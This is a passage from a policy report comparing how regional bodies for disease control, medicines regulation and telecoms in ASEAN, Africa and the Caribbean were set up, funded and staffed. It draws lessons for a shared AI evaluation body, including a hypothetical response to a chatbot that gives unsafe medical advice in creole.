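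Martinus also noted in 2022 that ASEAN had not set aside regional money for the centre. The Japanese and Australian pledges totalled $65 million, enough to fund it for a decade at $6.5 million a year. The pledges were generous, but they gave the other members little reason to contribute.

After the compromise, the centre seemed close to opening. The ministers were aiming for September 2022, although the funding details were still unconfirmed (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Health ministers set due date for regional infectious disease centre*). In August, ASEAN announced a secretariat in Bangkok and planned an official launch for November. Officials were to meet in Laos to choose a secretary general and a team with specialists from all ten countries (Japan-ASEAN Integration Fund's *ASEAN Opens Secretariat for Medical Emergencies in Thailand* (2022)). Bangkok Post's *Thai pandemic centre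 gets nod* gave a date for the opening ceremony.

Three years later, the members still had not concluded the agreement to establish the centre in law. In July 2025 a Thai diplomat urged the others to finish it in time for a signing that October. In September ten members sent a delegation to ECDC, the European Union's disease agency, and ECDC described the centre as "being set up" with help from Japan's aid agency. In May 2026 ASEAN's leaders "looked forward to" its establishment, and that September the Malaysian health ministry listed getting it running among the priorities for a ministers' meeting (Bernama's *ASEAN To Launch Strategic Health Agenda 2026-2030 At 17th AHMM* (2026)).

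Disagreement over the seat explains only part of the delay. The ministers reached their compromise about 18 months after the leaders' announcement, and more than four years have passed since then. Splitting the centre into three offices may have made the legal agreement harder to write. But ASEAN's haze and climate centres each have a single host, Indonesia and Brunei respectively, and neither was fully running in May 2026. The haze centre is the more discouraging case, since ASEAN governments first provided for it in a 2002 treaty.

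The AHA Centre took more than six years to go from treaty to permanent office, so ACPHEED, at just over six, is not yet unusually late by ASEAN's standards. But members could use the AHA Centre's interim office while they negotiated.

### Africa's disease agency and its medicines agency

The African Union has created two health bodies with different legal forms in the past decade, which makes them useful to compare. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) helps governments detect and respond to outbreaks. The African Medicines Agency is meant to coordinate the regulation of medicines across the continent, including joint reviews of some products.

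| | Africa CDC | African Medicines Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Formal decision | Statute adopted January 2016 | Treaty adopted February 2019 |
| In operation | January 2017 | First director-general appointed in 2025 |
| Ratifications | None needed | 15 needed, reached in 2021; about 30 of 55 members by 2025 |
| Seat | Addis Ababa, plus five regional centres | Kigali |
| Outside money | Pays for most programmes | More than €100 million pledged by European governments and the Gates Foundation for the agency and related work |
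| Independence from the African Union Commission | Started under the Commission; autonomous since 2022 | Separate agency from the start |

African leaders first called for a disease agency in July 2013, and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa made it urgent. They could open it within a year of adopting its statute because it began as a technical institution of the African Union, so no parliament had to ratify anything. It also had an experienced partner in the United States, which signed a cooperation agreement with the African Union in 2015 and lent advisers. The first director, John Nkengasong, came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

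The medicines agency's treaty needed ratification by national parliaments and took two years and nine months to enter into force. Eight months later, the African Union chose Rwanda as host from among several candidates, but the agency had no director-general for about another three years. Nigeria and South Africa, which have two of the continent's stronger regulators, had still not ratified the treaty in mid-2024. They had less to gain from the agency than countries with hardly any reviewers, although their joining would have helped its members more.

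Legal independence may justify some of the wait. The medicines agency answers to the states that ratified its treaty and can in principle hire and spend without going through the Commission. Africa CDC had to follow the Commission's hiring and purchasing procedures, which supporters of reform considered too slow for a health emergency. The heads of state agreed in February 2022 to make Africa CDC autonomous. In August 2024 it used its new authority to declare mpox a public health emergency for the continent.

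Africa CDC opened quickly and became independent five years later, while the medicines agency was independent on paper for years but had almost no staff. The European Commission also started within an existing structure when it put the AI Office inside one of its departments. For a field that changes as fast as AI, starting inside an existing body and becoming independent later looks like the better order, provided the members write down when they will review the arrangement. Otherwise, officials used to controlling the office will have little reason to give it up.

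Neither agency is evidence that African governments will pay most of a regional body's costs. In 2021 the Mastercard Foundation announced $1.3 billion for a vaccination programme with Africa CDC, about twice the African Union's annual budget. Most of that was for vaccines and their delivery, so it is weak evidence of who pays the salaries. But in 2016 the African Union's members agreed to reduce their dependence on donors by funding the union with a 0.2% levy on eligible imports, and many still don't apply it.

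### What the bodies that opened had in common

Regional bodies are most often explained as responses to a crisis. A crisis seems to get leaders to announce a body, but it does less to make officials finish the paperwork once the danger has passed. The tsunami led to the AHA Centre and Ebola to Africa CDC. Covid-19 was a larger crisis for Southeast Asia than either, but ACPHEED is still in preparation. Singapore opened its cybersecurity centre without any comparable disaster.

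Money does not explain the difference either, since ACPHEED and the medicines agency both had large pledges years before they had permanent staff. Nor does having a single location, since Africa CDC has a headquarters and five regional centres, in Egypt, Gabon, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia. It put the centres in countries with existing institutions and opened the headquarters without waiting for all five to be ready. A region that has to share offices among several countries could also choose countries with existing institutions and let one office start before the others.

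The need for a treaty fits the pattern of delays better. Africa CDC and the Singapore centre could start without one, while the medicines agency, ACPHEED and the haze centre all had to wait for a legal agreement. But the Pacific's aviation office has a treaty and has operated since 2007, and the AI Safety Network, which needs no treaty, still has no confirmed staff or budget. Avoiding a treaty removes one cause of delay, but governments that are in no hurry can still delay a body in other ways.

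The most convincing explanation is that somebody was able and willing to begin useful work before every member had done its part. Singapore could teach a course to whichever officials attended. The AHA Centre could help one country after one storm, and Africa CDC could place a few epidemiologists in Addis Ababa with others paying for them. The regional response team shows the limit of this approach, because Singapore could open its facility but needs ten other governments to supply it with information.

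Thailand doesn't fit the explanation easily. In 2022 it had a secretariat to offer and good reason to open it, and it could presumably have started with training or a regional bulletin. It may have held back because the other hosts would have objected to an office that began without an agreed mandate. The explanation is a reasonable guide to planning but no more, because there are fewer than ten bodies to compare and their work differs so much.

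For an AI body, this is another reason to begin with a single shared test, run by three or four evaluators inside an existing institute or university. In Southeast Asia, they might not have to buy computers. In May 2026, ASEAN's leaders welcomed the region's first shared high-performance computing facility, which has 4.2 petaflops of processing power and is open to researchers in all member states. That should be enough to run some open-weight models, if the evaluators can get time on it.

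The neighbours would still have no reason to start paying. To give them one, the host could set a time limit on its funding, as Singapore has for the response team. It might pay the full cost for two years and then half, with the team's size in the third year depending on what the others had contributed by then. After using the results for two years, a government would know what it stood to lose.

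### Who fills the posts

Governments free-ride with people as well as money. Each wants the regional office to have excellent staff but wants another ministry to give them up. ACPHEED's plan for specialists from all ten countries was a fair way to share the posts, and it was realistic in public health because every country has doctors. A 12-person AI team under the same rule would have to find one evaluator in Laos and another in Timor-Leste, and might end up with officials who had never tested a model.

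Most posts would be better filled by open competition, with two or three paid training places kept for members that have no specialists. The regional budget should pay the trainees' salaries so that the poorest ministries do not subsidise the office. ASEAN's civil service heads have already adopted guidelines on temporary assignments between countries, which the leaders' statement describes as a way to build technical skills and learn from one another. The guidelines mention digital transformation as a possible subject. A new AI body could use them instead of negotiating its own rules, although members would still have to agree to release people.

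A regional AI body could copy the AHA Centre's assessment teams by having evaluators keep their national jobs and come together for a few weeks when a widely used model fails in several countries at once. The body would get an emergency team that it could not afford to employ full-time, and the ministries would keep their staff for the rest of the year. This works only if the members have enough trained people between them, so the permanent office has to be set up before the team or borrow its trainers.

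### Whether the payer sets the agenda

A donor can usually steer a regional body without giving orders, because staff will spend their time on the projects it chooses to fund. In 2025 ASEAN's leaders encouraged South Korea to keep supporting the regional response team and the Singapore centre, and looked forward to joint training on how to respond to cryptocurrency thefts (ASEAN, 2025). South Korea has an interest in that subject because North Korean hackers steal a great deal of cryptocurrency. The training is also useful to Southeast Asian countries, which have plenty of online fraud of their own, and is a problem only if it displaces something they need more.

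Disputes between donors can also affect the regional body they support. China built Africa CDC's headquarters near Addis Ababa, which opened in 2023. American officials had objected to the project in 2020, suggesting that China might use the building to gain access to African health data, which China denied. Africa CDC kept working with both countries, but its staff had to manage a dispute between two large supporters. An AI safety office could face more serious disputes, because it would hold test results about American and Chinese companies.

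A host can also influence the body in less visible ways. Its officials meet the staff every week, its ministers can delay visas or a lease, and many of the staff may be its citizens. Singapore has been a generous host, and there is no sign that it has misused its position. Still, an evaluator whose salary came from the Singaporean government might hesitate to publish a poor result for a chatbot that the government had promoted to small firms. A member that wants to protect the body from this could insist that the director serve a fixed term and decide what to publish, and that no single government can dismiss her.

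Member governments can restrict a body's work as much as donors can. The AHA Centre delivers humanitarian aid in Myanmar but relies on the authorities there to let its deliveries through. In May 2026, ASEAN's leaders could only encourage "all relevant parties" to keep letting them through. In its July statement with foreign partners, ASEAN (2026) thanked members, the United Nations and private companies for funding the work. More money from members would not give the centre access to an area the army had closed.

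The members' own money matters most for work that nobody else would choose to fund. Suppose Japan paid for eight of the 12 posts in a regional AI team and the members paid for four. The Japanese-funded staff could do the language tests and training that everybody wanted. The other four could test a helpline in Tetum, or a Japanese company's chatbot, without asking the donor first. At £100,000 a post, those four posts would cost each of eight member states £50,000 a year.

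## Whether national authorities act on regional assessments: the record in medicines and telecommunications

Critics and supporters of regional bodies also disagree about whether a shared assessment changes what governments do when they keep the final decision. Critics expect ministries to carry on as before. Supporters think officials will act on findings they trust, especially if they helped to produce them. The best evidence comes from medicines, which several groups of states review jointly before each state decides whether to approve them.

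### From a company's application to a national decision

Reliance means that a national authority "takes into account and gives significant weight to" another body's assessment, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) definition quoted in *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* (Sithole, Ngum and colleagues, 2024). The authority still makes its own decision and remains responsible for the result. *Addressing the challenges of regulatory systems strengthening in small states* (Preston, Freitas Dias and colleagues, 2020) describes recognition as a stronger form, in which an authority adopts the other body's decision.

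In East Africa, for example, seven authorities in six countries assess medicines jointly. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the East African Community* (Ngum, Mashingia and colleagues, 2022) gives the official timetable. A company sends its application to Tanzania's authority, with data on how the medicine is made and evidence that it works. Tanzania's authority has 10 days to check that the application is complete. Two authorities complete a first review by day 65, and Uganda's authority leads any factory inspection. Around day 90, all seven discuss the medicine and send the company their questions. The regional recommendation is due by day 300.

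The company must then apply and pay a fee in each country where it wants to sell the medicine. National officials can use the joint review, so they should need to check only local requirements such as labelling, and they have about 90 days to decide. They can still refuse approval, whereas the European Union's central approvals bind its members. The company may also choose not to apply, so a low number of registrations may reflect its lack of interest in a small market as much as a government's neglect.

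### The Caribbean: many recommendations, one heavy user

The Caribbean Regulatory System serves the 15 members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) from the offices of their public health agency in Trinidad. It accepts only medicines that WHO or an established regulator, such as the American or Brazilian one, has already approved. Staff check that the company is offering exactly the same product, made at the same site, and review a shortened set of documents. They also ask for evidence that the medicine stays stable in a hot, humid climate. If they recommend the medicine, each government has 60 days to accept or reject it.

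*An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* (Liberti, Extavour and colleagues, 2020) found that regional reviews took a median of 57.5 days for the ten products approved in 2017 and 148 days for the eleven approved in 2018. Much of the increase came from a three-month vacancy in the only full-time technical post. National reviews in most Caribbean countries take years, according to Preston and colleagues. The comparison favours the regional system because it checks work that a larger regulator has already done, which is also why it needs so few people.

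In 2020 Liberti and colleagues had no data on what governments did with the recommendations. The public health agency later gave some figures, reported in The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025). A staff of three had recommended 353 products since 2017, of which Guyana had registered 164 (46%), Haiti five and the Bahamas two. The agency gave these countries as examples, so the list is incomplete. Jamaica, for instance, registered a hepatitis C cure that the system had recommended, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). But the agency would probably have mentioned any other country that had registered nearly as many products as Guyana.

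Guyana already had a department that registers medicines, with a 120-day target that it struggles to meet when it is busy. The recommendations give it a faster second route. Many of its neighbours have no such department. Liberti and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 55% of the non-Latin Caribbean countries legally required registration, and Devex's *Better together* quotes staff of the public health agency as saying that about a quarter of its members had procedures for it. Where importers can sell a medicine without registering it, the government has no decision to make on a recommendation. Some governments are still filling this gap. *Medical Products Bill aims to strengthen drug safety, production* (Belgrave, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the parliament of Barbados was considering a bill to tighten control over the quality and supply of medicines.

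But registrations understate the system's influence. The Bahamas has registered only two recommended products, but its chief pharmacist says the system was very important in choosing among the Covid-19 vaccines that donors and suppliers offered. The system has sent its members 742 safety reports. Its manager, Rian Extavour, described one case in DIA Global Forum's *Healthy People, Healthy Spaces, Healthy Caribbean* (2023). A company reported a fake version of its Covid-19 medicine in a member state. The regional staff knew whom to contact in that country and put the national regulator in touch with the company, and regulators began to clamp down on unauthorised imports.

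An AI body could work in much the same way, with Britain's or Singapore's institute as the established regulator and a local-language test instead of the climate data. Confirming that the product is the same would be harder, because a company can update a chatbot overnight, while changing a pill after approval requires a new manufacturing process.

### Southern Africa: applying to governments first

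Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began reviewing medicines together in 2013 under a scheme called ZAZIBONA, which now covers all 16 members of the Southern African Development Community. A company must apply to at least two of the active members before the joint review starts. One country's reviewers assess the medicine, a second country's reviewers check their work, and assessors from all the active members discuss it at a quarterly meeting. Each country where the company applied already has its application and fee when the recommendation arrives, so it doesn't have to wait for the company to apply.

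*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the scheme had finished reviewing 203 products by October 2019. The scheme recommended 56% of them and advised against 20%, and companies withdrew the rest. The median time to a recommendation was nine months in most years but 18 months in 2018. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* gives a median of 12 months for the 333 applications assessed by the end of 2021.

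Zimbabwe's authority took a median of about 20 months to review generic medicines by itself between 2018 and 2020 (*A Retrospective Analysis of Applications for Registration of Generic Medicines*). The reported times for joint reviews are much shorter, but they exclude the time that national authorities spend on an application before the joint discussion and after the recommendation. Some authorities also sent companies the joint questions late or not at all, so a company could hear from one government months before another.

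It is harder to tell how often governments acted on these reviews, because most of the active members did not list on their websites the medicines they had approved through joint reviews (Sithole and colleagues, 2024). Even in Zimbabwe, which coordinates the scheme, it accounted for only 11% of registrations in 2017 and 2019 and 4% in 2018, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*. Those shares suggest that few products go through the scheme but do not show how often Zimbabwe follows its advice.

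The smallest countries take little part in the reviews. An active member needs a law on registration and its own assessors, and in 2023 the Comoros, Eswatini and the Seychelles were non-active members, while Mauritius was an observer. Eswatini and Mauritius instead recognise South Africa's decisions, as does Namibia, which is larger. Recognition requires far fewer staff than joining the reviews, but gives these countries no say in how South Africa judges a medicine. A small state could adopt a similar rule for AI, such as barring its ministries from buying a chatbot that has failed a test by a named institute. It would have to make an exception for products the institute has never tested in the local language.

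### East Africa: quick in Tanzania, slow elsewhere

East Africa's first joint assessment covered two cancer medicines that the Swiss company Roche applied to sell in 2015. Mainland Tanzania registered them within four months, and Kenya and Uganda followed. Roche chose not to apply in the other countries. By August 2019 the scheme had considered 83 applications and recommended 36 products (Mashingia, Ahonkhai and colleagues, 2020, *Eight years of the East African Community Medicines Regulatory Harmonization initiative*). The median assessment took 372 days, including 170 that companies spent answering questions, but by 2019 the median had fallen to 240 days. *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities* puts the later totals at about 202 products reviewed and 107 recommended.

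Outcomes after a joint recommendation varied by country. Mashingia and colleagues give the national review times and delays. The last column comes from *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* (Miletic, Adam and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 12 drug companies in 2022.

| Country | National review alone, by 2017 | Registration after a joint recommendation | Companies reporting a licence within 90 days |
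|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania (mainland) | 10–12 months | 60–90 days | 83% |
| Kenya | 8–14 months | 120–180 days | None |
| Uganda | 14–16 months | 120–180 days | None |
| Rwanda | No reviews before the scheme | 120–180 days | None |
| Burundi | No reviews before the scheme | 334–912 days (two products) | 17% |

The survey is small, and drug companies have an interest in faster approval, but their answers broadly agree with the regulators' figures. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 documents from across the continent, found the same problem. The median time for an East African joint review had fallen from 553 days to 259, but eight of the documents listed delays in national registration after a joint recommendation as a barrier.

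The delay can cancel the benefit of the joint review. A company that got its recommendation in 240 days and then waited 120 to 180 days for Kenya would need 12 to 14 months in all, while Kenya's own review took 8 to 14 months. Many of the companies that Miletic and colleagues surveyed concluded that applying directly to governments was faster. The joint route is more attractive to a company that wants to sell in several countries, because the company can prepare one set of data and answer one list of questions.

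Part of the delay comes from missing documents. One regulator told Ngum and colleagues that members received only a list of approved products, without the assessment report they needed for national registration. Companies also take time to apply and pay, and the figures in the table include that time. The final paperwork is probably a smaller problem. *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines* reports that Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Zanzibar take less than 30 days to issue an approval once they have a scientific opinion.

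Companies may also avoid joint reviews because the reviews are stricter. Some national authorities had waived proof that the body absorbs certain generic medicines in the same way as the originals, but the joint assessors required it. If an AI body offered voluntary tests, the companies with the weakest products would have a similar reason to avoid them. A regional AI team should therefore choose some of the products it tests instead of waiting for suppliers to volunteer.

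The scheme's clearest effect may be on governments' own capacity to regulate medicines. When it began in 2012, Burundi, Rwanda and Zanzibar regulated medicines through departments or boards inside their health ministries. By 2020 Rwanda and Zanzibar had semi-autonomous authorities, and Burundi was close to approving one. All seven authorities told Ngum and colleagues that the joint work had helped them build the skills to assess medicines. These accounts come largely from people who run or take part in the scheme, and the governments might have set up the authorities anyway. But the joint sessions give officials from weaker authorities regular practice with experienced colleagues.

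### One telecoms regulator for five islands

Five Caribbean states went further and set up a shared regulator by treaty in May 2000: Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Together they have well under a million people. Their Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL) was the first regional telecoms regulator in the world, according to the World Bank's *Telecommunications reform in the OECS* (2006). The World Bank's *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL)* describes a council of ministers, a regional directorate with the technical staff, and a national commission in each state. The directorate does the analysis and drafts common rules, and the national commissions issue licences and deal with the companies.

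The system works fastest when the ministers can decide together. At a single meeting in Saint Lucia in March 2009, they approved new rates for telephone companies to charge one another for connecting calls (ECTEL's *Decision on Interconnection Rates from the 19th Council of Ministers’ Meeting* (2009)). The directorate had recommended basing the rates on a model of what it costs to carry a call. All five countries could use the model, which one country could hardly have justified building for itself.

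Rules that need national legislation take longer. In 2005 and 2006, ECTEL consulted on quality standards for telephone and internet services, which it adopted in 2007. Saint Lucia put them into national law that year, Dominica and Saint Kitts and Nevis in 2008, and Grenada in 2009. Digital Regulation Platform's *The ECTEL experience of quality of service regulation* (2020) lists only these four countries, not Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Almost 16 years after the treaty, ECTEL (2016) was still asking the national commissions to consult on consumer protection rules for electronic communications.

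ECTEL's effect on prices is hard to establish. Competition may not lower prices much on a small island, where companies have to share few customers and each may be too small to operate cheaply. *Competition and Regulation of Mobile Phones in Small Island Nations* (2017) describes this problem. *Caribbean co‐operation* (DeFreitas, Kenny and Schware, 2001) emphasised cuts in telephone rates, but it was written only a year after the treaty. The governments had started opening their markets in 1998, so any early cuts may have resulted more from that decision, or the negotiations around it, than from the new regulator.

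The World Bank's *market reforms are worth effort* later estimated that the wider region, which had 133 telephone lines (mostly mobile) for every 100 people in 2015, would have had 38 fewer per 100 without reform. It attributed about 16% of the gain to competition and the rest to privatisation and effective regulation. The number of extra lines implies a population of around seven million, many times that of ECTEL's members, so the estimate cannot show what ECTEL achieved.

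In 2015, while Cable & Wireless was merging with its rival Columbus, the internet provider FLOW announced higher broadband prices. ECTEL called the increases "unacceptable" and rejected changes to a draft agreement with the merging companies, according to Searchlight's *FLOW price increases ‘unacceptable’* (2015). ECTEL had a treaty, technical staff and national commissions that license the networks, yet it was objecting to increases FLOW had already announced. A regional AI body would probably have less influence over chatbot companies, because they need neither a licence nor a local network.

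### A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in creole

Where the law requires registration, a medicine stays off the market until officials decide, so the company has good reason to press them. By contrast, people are already using a chatbot when evaluators test it, so its maker gains nothing by asking the ministry to hurry.

Suppose a regional team puts 200 health questions to a popular chatbot in the French-based creole of an island of 150,000 people. Eighteen replies could seriously harm someone, including one that gives the wrong dose of paracetamol for a baby. When the team asks the same questions in English, only two replies could cause serious harm. The island has no AI law, but it has laws on public purchasing, consumer protection, telecommunications and personal data. Its health ministry runs a patient helpline built on the same model as the chatbot.

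The health ministry can act first. Its chief medical officer can warn people on the radio, in creole, on the day the report arrives, without any special legal power. As the helpline's customer, the ministry can have nurses answer creole speakers until the supplier fixes the problem. Its contract should let it suspend the service, stop paying during the suspension, and require a new test before the service resumes. Without that clause, it can still stop using the product but may have to keep paying.

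The ministry's contract gives it no control over the chatbot that people use on their own phones. The consumer protection office could act if the company advertised the chatbot as fluent in creole or as a source of medical advice, since consumer laws commonly forbid misleading claims. Its case would be weaker if the chatbot were free and its terms of use told people to consult a doctor. The company may have no office or assets on the island, so it could ignore a fine. The office could much more easily enforce the law against a local phone company that includes the chatbot in its data plans.

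The telecommunications commission licenses that phone company. It could ask the company to text a warning to customers and stop promoting the chatbot, but whether it could require this would depend on the licence. Blocking the chatbot would be drastic, because it would also cut off everyone who uses it safely in English. A government that can block a chatbot over medical advice might also block one before an election, so any block should need a court's approval.

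The data protection authority, if the island has one, could ask what the company does with the health details that people type in. But data protection law is poorly suited to the problem, because a wrong dose is not a breach of privacy. Italy's authority got OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023, mainly over its use of personal data, but Italy has almost 60 million people and could rely on EU law, advantages the island lacks.

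The chatbot's maker could solve the problem for every island at once, perhaps by having the chatbot refer creole speakers with medical questions to a nurse. The regional team should therefore write to the company on the first day, on behalf of all the governments whose people speak the language. The governments can warn the public at the same time, since the warning would not help anyone misuse the chatbot.

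The process would most likely stall before anyone reached these legal questions. If the team sends its report to "the government", the digital ministry may forward it to the health ministry, which may ask the attorney general who is responsible. Each government should name an official to receive such reports, and a deputy. The official will need the exact questions and replies, translations, and the date and version of the test, so that a local nurse can check the worst answers the same afternoon. With only a summary, the nurse would have to wait for the evidence, much as East African regulators waited for their assessment reports.

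Governments could also agree in advance on what happens if one of them does not reply. For example, the regional team might publish a warning under its own name after 48 hours unless that government objects. Each government would keep its right to decide, but a failure to reply would no longer block the warning. The team should then repeat the test whenever the company says it has fixed the problem, and publish what each government did and when.
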